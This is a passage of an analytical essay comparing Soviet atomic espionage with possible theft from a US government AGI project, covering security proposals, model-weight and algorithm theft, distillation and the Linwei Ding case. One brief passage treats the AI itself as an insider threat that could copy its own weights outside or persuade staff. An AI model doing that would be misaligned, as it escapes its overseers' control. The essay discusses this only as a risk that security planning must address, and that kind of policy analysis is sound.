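Flerov had worked on that bomb and was the last scientist to leave the test tower. But he had never seen the intelligence and could not say which parts of it had saved time. He also thought Soviet state security was claiming too much of the credit, which gave him a motive to keep his estimate low. When the same author interviewed him again in Moscow a few months later, he said perhaps 18 months or two years. That is close to what the American officials had said, and his motive to play down the spies' contribution makes such a high estimate somewhat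 more credible.

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway writes that "the best estimates suggest" the Soviet Union "could have built" a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Counting from August 1949, those dates imply that espionage saved 16 to 40 months. Holloway is reporting other people's estimates, though this is the figure most easily mistaken for a finding from the Soviet archives. He also says what the Soviet Union could have done, not what it would have done. In 2018 he told the museum only that Soviet physicists would have gone "more slowly." He added that records declassified since his book would change some details but not the basic story.

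The Department of Energy refers readers to Holloway's book and one other for such estimates, so its figure is not independent evidence.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin thinks Soviet designers "surely saved much uncertainty" by using the material, but he leaves open whether they saved any time, because they checked and adapted it so laboriously. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, though, because the designers already know what to calculate and test.

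In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin also said that Fuchs and Hall supplied only a basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas. He understates what Fuchs sent, which included quantitative data and, according to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway, a sketch with important dimensions.

Holloway and Gordin are the only people in the table who worked through Soviet records. Those records cover what happened, such as when a reactor started or who read a stolen report, so the two historians are also guessing when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without its spies. They do know much more about the project than Dean did.

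### What the estimates leave out

Dean's figure covers only Fuchs, while Holloway's covers all intelligence about the American bomb. Neither includes the British reports of 1941, which helped persuade Stalin to restart uranium research in 1942. Without any spying, Kurchatov might have had no laboratory when Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945. The laboratory was small, but Kurchatov had been designing its first reactor since 1943, according to The New York Review of Books.

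The estimates also assume that the Soviet Union would still have learned a great deal without spies. After Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb would work, which American scientists had not known when they started. Soviet managers also had the Smyth Report. Gordin says the report could include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. The US government was therefore willing to publish facts that might each save a rival about as much time as Dean thought Fuchs had saved.

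American forecasts from before the test offer a rough check, because the forecasters did not know how much the spies had taken. In his talk, Gordin described how widely they differed:

- Groves eventually settled on 20 years. He believed he controlled nearly all the world's known uranium, but this was secret, so he could not give it as a reason.
- The chemist Irving Langmuir told Congress in the fall of 1945 that it would take two and a half years.
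- Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues' abilities tended to say about five years.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the physicists who forecast how long an unaided program would need were right, the spies saved about a year. But those physicists did not know when the Soviet project had started or how much uranium it had, so their forecasts may have been close to the actual time by luck.

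### A model with two dates

A bomb needs both a design and enough fissile material, and different people can work on the two at the same time. Let D be the date when the design is ready and P the date when there is enough plutonium. If assembly and testing take no extra time, the first test happens on the later of the two dates:

T = max(D, P)

A stolen design makes D earlier. This brings the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished last, and the test still cannot happen before P. The table uses invented numbers, counted in months from the start of a crash program. Each cell gives the date without theft, then the date with it.

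| Invented case | Design ready | Plutonium ready | First test | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium comes last | 42 → 30 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 | 0 |
| Design comes last | 60 → 30 | 48 → 48 | 60 → 48 | 12 |
| Theft also speeds production | 42 → 30 | 56 → 48 | 56 → 48 | 8 |

When the design would have been finished last, the theft saves the designers 30 months but brings the test forward by only 12, because they still have to wait for plutonium. In the bottom row, managers learn of a quicker way to produce plutonium from stolen reports. This saves the program eight months, even though the design would have been ready in time without the theft.

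Stolen information affected the Soviet choice of production route by drawing Kurchatov's attention to plutonium in 1943. But the Smyth Report publicly described plutonium production in August 1945, and Kurchatov did not have enough uranium for a large reactor before then. The early tip gave him time to plan, but it probably saved less than the two years between the tip and the report.

The model can also account for Gordin's point about uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an untried design has a one-in-four chance of failing its first test, and that a failure costs a year because the test uses up the plutonium. Even if D and P stay the same, a design that is certain to work would then save nothing three times in four and a year the fourth, or three months on average (0.25 × 12).

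Soviet leaders had reason to worry about a failure. In a closed session of the Joint Committee in October 1949, Senator Tom Connally remarked that the Russians "didn't know themselves that they had the bomb until it went off." *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes him in a discussion of Gordin's book.

### What held up the Soviet bomb

The Soviet project mostly resembles the case in which plutonium comes last. The test came four years after Stalin ordered the crash program. Almost three of those years passed before the large plutonium reactor started, and its shutdown caused further delay. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck. Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year, which is as much as the lowest estimate in the table for the time saved by the spies.

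The strongest argument that the spies did save time concerns Fuchs's warning that a plutonium gun would not work. Without it, Soviet designers might have worked on a gun until they had reactor plutonium to measure. They would then have had to start on implosion late, so the date of the design would have depended on when they got their first samples:

D = date of the first samples + time needed to develop implosion

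Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944 and tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, but it had already begun studying implosion and had far more people and equipment than Khariton. The experimental Soviet reactor started in December 1946 and could have produced small samples well before the large one opened. Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission in uranium, so he would have known what to look for. If the Soviets had found the problem in late 1947 or during 1948 and needed one to two years to develop implosion, they would have had a design between late 1948 and the end of 1950. The plutonium was ready in mid-1949, so on these guesses the warning saved between nothing and about a year and a half.

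If implosion had taken longer, the Soviets could have built a gun-type uranium bomb instead. They could not have done so before 1951, when their plants first produced highly enriched uranium, and they would probably have needed longer to produce enough of it. This fits Holloway's dates, although he does not say that anyone derived them this way.

The improved bombs that the Soviet Union tested in 1951 show that its designers were very capable, but not when they would have finished a first bomb without help. Weapons and Warfare, among others, cites these bombs as evidence of what the designers could have done alone, and describes one with a core of both uranium-235 and plutonium. A bomb of that kind could not have been ready much earlier, whoever designed it, because enriched uranium was scarce. The designers had also spent years studying Fuchs's description of the American bomb and had given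 priority to copying it.

Holloway argues that Soviet physicists could make good use of the intelligence because their own research was advanced. For the same reason, they would not have needed it for long. A saving of a few months to two years fits the record best. A much larger saving is plausible only if these physicists would have been very slow to solve implosion without the intelligence, even with the Smyth Report and unlimited support from Stalin.

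### What the saved time may have changed

Saving even a year could have mattered in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In the summer before the test, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was preoccupied with the atomic bomb and did nothing. At the end of January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, partly in response to the Soviet test. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees on a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Stalin signed them within about a month. If the Soviet test had come a year or two later, both governments might also have decided later.

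But Schweber and Wellerstein think Gordin gives the test too much credit for what followed by making it so central to the Cold War. They note that hostility between the two countries went back to 1917. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the West was not inclined to exploit its monopoly, so ending it early may have changed less than Hall had hoped.

The spies also affected Soviet policy before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the United States had nine nuclear weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and that Moscow knew from Fuchs that there were only a few. This made it easier for Stalin to take a hard line over Germany. He risked a confrontation with the United States by blockading Berlin in 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet nuclear test.

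The most serious claim is that the stolen secrets helped cause the Korean War. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev discuss the connection in their 2009 book *Spies*. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

Timing is the easier part of this argument to defend. North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If the spies saved even a year, without them Stalin would have had to decide about Korea before he had a tested bomb. Only Gordin's suggestion that the spies may have saved no time clearly conflicts with this. Even on his view, they made a failure or a long delay less likely.

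It is harder to show that the bomb changed Stalin's mind. He had other reasons to think an invasion had become safer. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in mid-1949, and the Communists won the civil war in China that October. On September 24, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet Politburo again told the North Koreans not to attack, which suggests that the bomb alone was not enough to persuade him.

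Holloway also doubts that the test made Stalin feel secure. The Soviet government kept it secret, made misleading statements after Truman announced it, and, according to Schweber and colleagues, did not officially confirm it until 1951. If the government had been counting on the bomb to deter the Americans, it would have had good reason to say that it had one. Stalin might still have expected Truman's announcement to have some deterrent effect without confirming it himself. But in 1950 the Soviet Union had few bombs, and the United States still sent troops to defend South Korea within days of the invasion.

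The bomb may still have been one of several reasons for Stalin's decision. He may have overestimated how much it would frighten the Americans, and the fact that they intervened does not prove he expected them to. But the spies caused the war only if Stalin would have refused Kim in 1950 without a bomb, despite the Communist victory in China and the American withdrawal, and would have kept refusing after he got one a year or two later. There is little evidence that he would have done either.

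## Proposals for a government-run AGI project and their security plans

Three well-known American proposals for a government-run AGI project appeared between June 2024 and April 2025. A former AI researcher predicted such a project, a congressional commission recommended one, and two consultants worked out how to protect one. The researcher and the consultants expect China to try to steal what the project makes, and they think private companies cannot prevent this alone. By early October 2026, the US government had become more involved in AI but had not started such a project.

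### Who proposed what

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI could be only a few years away. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud computing firms and the government, and did not think the government had to nationalize them. He also expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

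Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved in November 2024, recommends first a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission asked Congress for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating," the highest priority in the defense procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before lower-priority ones. The commission wanted the wartime project's money and urgency, but neither request is a security measure, and the recommendation leaves open how to keep the results from China.

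*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, contains the most detailed security plan. It discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, but most of its measures would apply equally to AGI. The Harrises think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project. Private companies would do the daily work, because most of the specialists the Harrises asked, including some in government, doubted that a government department could. Investors would keep paying for AI development, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI.

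Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators and AI researchers. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and the published version has many redactions, so readers cannot check some of its strongest claims, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

### What there would be to steal

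An AGI project would have two main things to protect. The first is the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the training. The file can take up terabytes, but according to AI Frontiers, someone with unrestricted access could trivially copy it.

The second is the project's algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make training or running AI models cheaper or better. Some of these are in code, but a researcher can also remember them. AI researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some of the most valuable secrets to another expert in ten minutes. Fuchs, by contrast, had to pass on most of his information in writing.

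Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets need protection years before the weights do, because the weights of today's models will soon be out of date, while companies are already developing the methods they will use to build AGI. He estimated in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough.

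Aschenbrenner also describes how little skill a theft could require. According to a US indictment, a Google engineer pasted the contents of source files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. Aschenbrenner says the engineer attracted suspicion only after doing other careless things, such as starting a company in China.

### RAND's five security levels

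Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, draws on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur hackers, and untargeted attacks by more capable groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
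| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organizations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, when the theft is a top priority |

AI Frontiers describes a level 5 attacker as an organization of at least 1,000 people that can work on one target for years. Its hackers could attack the project's network while its officers recruited employees of every rank. Other specialists could tamper with computer parts before delivery, or infer details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Insiders appear in the table at level 3, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, as Fuchs did, could be part of a level 5 operation.

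To meet level 5, a project would have to store its weights on a completely isolated network. It would also have to disable most communication in hardware, inspect devices regularly, and add noise or time delays to reduce the information leaked through emissions. Harris and Harris report one security expert's estimate that even level 4 would take a year and a half to two years. He thought level 5 would almost certainly require new data centers. A former cyber operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told them that even people who know cybersecurity and have read the RAND report underestimate how hard level 5 would be.

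Nevo told AI Frontiers that a government AI project would need level 5 only if it had to keep out a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. The commission's proposed race for AGI would clearly meet that condition. Even then, he said, not everyone would have to work in a sealed facility. Most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups whose work does.

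This is Groves's need-to-know rule applied to a file. It should be easier to enforce than the original, because a computer system can refuse access and record every attempt, while Groves had to depend on people not talking. But it protects only the weights. More people know the algorithmic secrets, which probably explains why Aschenbrenner wants much broader restrictions than Nevo does.

The weights also become harder to protect once people outside the project can use the model. Nevo says nobody knows how to reliably connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that users cannot extract sensitive information from it. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A rival can also copy much of what a model can do, without copying its weights, by training another model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation.

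### Isolated buildings and trusted hardware

Aschenbrenner wants data centers with no connection to outside networks and physical security like that of the most secure military bases, including cleared staff and a response team on site. The data centers that run the finished model would need the same protection as those that train it, because they would also hold its weights.

Harris and Harris would put the data centers on undeveloped land far from cities, where spies would find it harder to watch or enter them and a rival's attack would endanger fewer people. Harris and Harris would also move the research offices out of cities, since a microphone is easier to hide in a crowded area. Inside the data centers, the servers would stand well away from the walls so that outsiders could not pick up their signals. Intelligence agencies would help design both the buildings and the AI chips from the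 start, because Harris and Harris believe that nobody can add this much protection to an existing site.

They also want the United States to make far more of the equipment itself, because many data center parts come from China and someone could tamper with them before delivery. They are especially concerned about a small chip that monitors a server and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of these chips, and Chinese intelligence could try to infiltrate it.

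Part of Harris and Harris's plan is meant to prevent sabotage. Former special forces operators who toured a data center with them described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Harris and Harris argue that sabotage could also lead to theft, because a rival could steal the model weights if the project had to move its work to a less secure site.

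### Clearances, monitoring and separation

Aschenbrenner would have all researchers work in a SCIF, a sealed facility that the US government uses for highly classified information. They would need security clearances and take regular integrity tests. Managers would monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave, and rigidly separate what different people knew. Running any code would require approval from more than one person. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency (NSA) introduced a similar rule for sensitive decisions after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013.

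Harris and Harris focus more on monitoring people than on separating teams. Investigators would ask applicants where their relatives live and where they have traveled, then check the answers against other sources. Employees would hand over personal phones and laptops for review, and security staff would monitor their communications. Harris and Harris consider the ordinary Top Secret clearance process too slow and say it misses much information that anyone can find or buy. They suggest private background checks, with an executive order that lets companies hire and dismiss people based on the results.

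The hardest personnel question for a project aimed at China is whether to employ Chinese citizens. A senior researcher at a leading American AI company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the company's researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers came from China and warns that the government might not be able to complete background checks on many of them.

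Harris and Harris would expand Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps US national laboratories employ foreigners, and remove people who could not pass the checks. They do not propose banning foreigners. But they say that China pressures researchers, including some US citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives and property in China. The checks would therefore burden some Americans because of where their families live.

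They recommend a counterintelligence team that would look for spies and also act against foreign intelligence services and rival AI projects, and they accept that this could provoke retaliation. They also treat the AI as a possible insider threat. The project would have to contain its models so that none could copy its own weights to an outside computer, and if a model became persuasive enough, nobody could use it alone.

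### What they take from Los Alamos

Aschenbrenner's essay on security uses the history of the bomb more than the other proposals do. He asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He tells how Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. He recommends a memoir by a defector from Soviet military intelligence but does not mention the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project.

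The graphite story shows that withholding a result can work against a rival who has nobody inside the project, but it is little evidence that withholding would work against a rival who has a spy there.

AI Frontiers opens with Los Alamos as an example of total secrecy and also leaves out its spies. Harris and Harris mention the Manhattan Project only when describing other people's calls for a new one. The unredacted part of their report discusses disloyal employees at length but mentions neither Los Alamos nor the atomic spies. They and Aschenbrenner rely on recent thefts from technology companies, whose methods are closer to those that would be used to steal AI. The atomic cases would also have shown what a foreign intelligence service can obtain over several years from a few well-placed employees of a secret government project.

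### The US government's role in October 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies still own and build their models.

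According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, Trump ordered federal agencies on the day of the accord to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The accord's title therefore does not mean that anyone has built a superintelligence.

On October 4, Trump put the head of the US intelligence agencies in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend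 ways to improve the federal response under existing law. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not be an AI research laboratory.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission comes closest to a government AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the department to combine federal scientific data with its national laboratories' computers, and to train AI models and agents that speed up research. Harris and Harris thought the same department would have to oversee a superintelligence project. But the mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI, and the department works on it openly with private companies and universities.

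None of the three is a government-run AGI project. The force could still recommend one in its report, which is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days started with the announcement. Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true.

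## Whether theft would speed a rival's AGI program as it sped the Soviet bomb

Spies probably saved the Soviet bomb program between a few months and two years. They could not have saved it much more time, because the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. A rival that stole from a government-run AGI project might gain less time than that or much more, depending on what it stole and how much computing power ("compute") it already had.

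### What a thief would still have to do

The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb for four years before it tested a copy. A fuller description would not have helped it build the mines, reactors and chemical plants much faster.

Model weights are different because they are the finished product, and a rival needs only enough compute to run them. The atomic spies never delivered a finished bomb, but Aschenbrenner's image of the Nazis getting a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos fits the theft of weights, because a duplicate bomb would have included its plutonium.

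Algorithmic secrets are closer to what the spies delivered. Those that make training cheaper resemble the data on gaseous diffusion that Fuchs sent from New York. Others could give a rival a new way to make progress. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected developers to hit a "data wall," where more compute would no longer produce better models, and thought the methods for getting past it would be crucial to AGI. Such a method would be more like Fuchs's warning about the plutonium gun, which pointed Soviet designers to implosion before they had any plutonium to test.

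| What the rival takes | Closest thing in the bomb case | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished bomb | Find compute to run the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Fuchs's reports on implosion and diffusion | Find compute and train its own model |
| Chip and data center designs | Plans of the plants that made fissile material | Make the chips, build the data center and train a model |
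| A public model's answers | Nothing close | Train an imitation |

### Compute in the place of plutonium

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because a rival needs it whatever else it steals. But a country with large technology companies would start with some compute in its existing data centers, whereas no country had a stock of plutonium before it set out to build a bomb. Chips can also run one model after another, unlike plutonium, which a bomb uses up.

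In the model used earlier for the Soviet bomb, the first test came on the later of two dates, when the design was ready and when there was enough plutonium. For AGI, let D be the date when the rival has a working method or a stolen model, and C the date when it has enough compute to use it:

T = max(D, C)

Stealing a bomb design mostly affected D. Stealing from an AI project can also make C earlier by reducing the compute a rival needs. A rival that steals a trained model only has to run it, which takes much less compute than training one. Stealing better training methods would let the rival train its own model with less compute.

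The table uses invented numbers, counted in months from today. The leader has its methods at month 20 and a finished AGI at month 24. Without theft, the rival would have its own methods at month 32 and enough compute to train with them at month 42. Training takes no extra time. Each cell gives the date without theft, then the date with it.

| Invented case | Method or model in hand | Enough compute | Rival's first AGI | Months saved |
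|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, compute to run them ready | 32 → 26 | 42 → 24 | 42 → 26 | 16 |
| Weights stolen, compute to run them short | 32 → 26 | 42 → 34 | 42 → 34 | 8 |
| Algorithmic secrets stolen | 32 → 20 | 42 → 36 | 42 → 36 | 6 |

In the top row, the rival steals the weights two months after the leader finishes and can use them at once. In the middle row, it must wait for chips, as the Soviet designers waited for plutonium. Having "enough" chips is a matter of degree. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run the same model, but only about a tenth as many copies.

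The bottom row depends on how fast methods improve. Aschenbrenner put the trend in 2024 at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that each year a developer needs only about a third as much compute for the same result. A rival whose methods are a year behind therefore needs about three times as much. If its supply of compute also grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it closes that gap in six months through the two trends together. Let *a* be the yearly improvement in methods and *c* the yearly growth in compute, both in orders of magnitude:

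months saved = months behind in methods × a / (a + c) = 12 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 6

The field changes a lot in two years, so the rate could be quite different now. The theft saves four months at half Aschenbrenner's rate and eight months at twice his rate.

Stolen methods would save the rival far more time if it could not have found them soon itself. If it needed until month 60 to get past an obstacle like the data wall, the same theft would bring its AGI forward from month 60 to month 36. Stolen methods would also spare it some failed training runs, as Fuchs's description made a failed first test less likely.

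Theft can also weaken controls on scarce resources. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers. By his figures, a year's worth of stolen methods would roughly offset that increase. Similarly, Groves tried to control the world's uranium supply, but stolen information on implosion helped the Soviet Union build a bomb without enriched uranium, which it could not yet produce.

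### The leader's lead as an upper limit

A rival cannot steal a model before the leader has built it, so stealing weights can save the rival at most the length of the leader's lead, which is 18 months in the invented example (42 − 24). The theft in the top row saves 16 months because it happened two months after the leader finished.

Stealing algorithmic secrets can at most erase the leader's advantage in methods, but a rival that also had more compute could then finish first. Aschenbrenner worries about this because he thinks China may be able to build data centers and power plants faster than the United States.

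The United States tested its first bomb just over four years before the Soviet Union did, and spies had shortened that gap. If they saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the gap would otherwise have been five to six years, so spying closed between a fifth and a third of it. A rival that stole an AGI's weights and had the compute to run them could close nearly all of its gap with the leader.

In AI that lag may be short. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the group's index of overall capability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's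 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Other comparisons give a wider range. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), using a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

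Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's index understates it by as much, the gap is nearly eight months rather than four. But the paper also warns that people who run private tests often rely on outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting would lower their scores.

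Even eight months is much less than four years. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a rival whose methods were four months behind would need only about one and a half times the leader's compute. He expected the secrets to be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, which implies a lead of two to four years at that rate, or somewhat less if other improvements add to the rate.

He did expect American companies to pull years ahead because they had stopped publishing their advances, but only if they kept them secret. He warned that without better security they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The gap between released models is small, as he would expect after such a leak, but it could also be small because other developers found the same methods independently or learned from the models the leaders had released.

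A secret project could have a longer lead than these figures suggest, because they cover only released models. A project that released nothing could use its best model internally for a year before a rival knew what the model could do. The project would also publish no papers, and fewer of its employees would leave for other companies. But the rival might have unreleased models too, and its best one might not be open. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between two secret programs.

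Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would give it none. If he is right, a theft that saved a rival a year could do great harm even if the United States still finished first.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy much of a public model through distillation, without stealing anything. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1. R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. If OpenAI is right, distillation partly explains why open models are so close behind, and the measured gap already includes its effect.

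A developer that sells access to its model gives every customer examples of what a competing model should produce. The bomb case has no close parallel. Nobody could learn to build a bomb by watching one explode, although Meshcheryakov, who had watched the American test at Bikini, could tell Beria whether the Soviet explosion looked the same.

A secret project could prevent this kind of copying by letting only its own staff use the model, which is another reason its lead might be longer. But it would give up the income and most of the practical benefits of wider use. If it offered the model to the public, or even to many government offices, a rival could try to copy the model by collecting its answers.

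### How soon a stolen model goes out of date

The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a copy of an American design from 1945. The Americans had better bombs by 1949, but the design's age hardly mattered because a bomb built to it could still destroy a city.

AI models lose much of their value sooner than bomb designs do. If open models stay about four months behind, a rival that steals the best closed model on its release will have a model no better than what anyone can download four months later. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024, saying that GPT-4's weights would not do much for China without the recipe. Stealing one model would give the rival a few months' advantage at most. To keep up, it would need a source who stayed in place, as Fuchs did for eight years, or repeated access to the network.

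The exception is a model that can do AI research. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals the weights of an automated researcher just as AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The stolen model would still go out of date, but by then it could have helped build its successor. The theft itself would still, at most, bring the rival level with the developer it stole from. After that, the rival's progress would depend mostly on how many copies of the model it could run, and therefore on compute.

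Without the theft, the leader might have quickly pulled further ahead during this period. The theft could therefore bring forward the rival's later models by much more than the few months that separated the two programs at the time of the theft.

### If progress comes mainly from scale

One argument for worrying less about AI spies relies on the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will produce extremely powerful AI once developers make the models large enough. If so, a lagging country mainly lacks chips and money, which spies cannot supply, and AI may have no secret as valuable as the implosion design.

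The argument is largely sound for algorithmic secrets. If compute grows tenfold a year (c = 1) and methods improve at half Aschenbrenner's rate (a = 0.25), stealing a year's lead in methods saves the rival about two and a half months instead of six. If methods did not improve at all, the theft would save no time.

But the argument covers only what spies can learn, not the weights they could steal. Scale makes the weights more valuable to a thief, because they are the result of a training run that the rival lacks the compute to do itself. Suppose the rival in the top row of the invented example needed until month 66, rather than month 42, to gather enough compute for training. The theft would then save it 40 months instead of 16.

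Larger models also take more compute to run, so the rival might have to wait longer before it could use the file, though it would still need far less compute than the leader used for training. If progress comes mainly from scale, then, a project has less reason to worry about what its researchers remember and more reason to guard the file.

Scale also takes engineering, because thousands of chips have to work together as one machine for a long training run. A rival with enough chips might still not know how to manage that. Spies can steal this kind of knowledge, and an employee did so in the best-documented American case of AI theft.

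### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose theft Aschenbrenner describes, took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card for moving data quickly inside an AI supercomputer, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department does not list model weights among them.

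Counts of the material vary considerably. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, reports a total of about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets.

While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google ID card so that he would seem to be in the office while he promoted the company in China.

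In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20, because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

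On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day for the trade-secret thefts, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

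In the two-date model, Ding's files would mainly affect C, because they could help a rival get more computing power sooner. Like the diffusion plant figures that Fuchs received from Kellex, they do not provide the means to build what they describe. China would still have needed a factory that could make the chips or someone willing to sell them.

Little suggests that the theft sped up Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train models, but Ding's lawyers told the court before his sentencing that the company was defunct. The State Department still sanctioned Zhisuan on October 19, saying it had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that it said had financed Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing.

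The case is better evidence of how much one employee could take than of how much a rival could gain. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Ding had to persuade investors that his files were useful, whereas Fuchs supplied a state program whose scientific head read what arrived and asked for what was missing. Ding's 2,000 pages might have been worth much more to a program like that.

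## What the spy cases imply for staffing, secrecy and oversight

People planning a government-run AGI project could draw three different conclusions from the atomic spies. One is that the Army's security was careless and a careful project would do better. Another is that spies will get into any project this important, so plans shouldn't depend on keeping them out. The third is that secrecy did enough harm during the war that a new project should have less of it. Good evidence supports each conclusion, and each leads to a different answer about whom to hire and what to tell them.

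### The case for better vetting

In April 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported no known breach of American defenses against atomic spying since mid-1946. The later losses they listed, through Fuchs and Pontecorvo, came from the British program.

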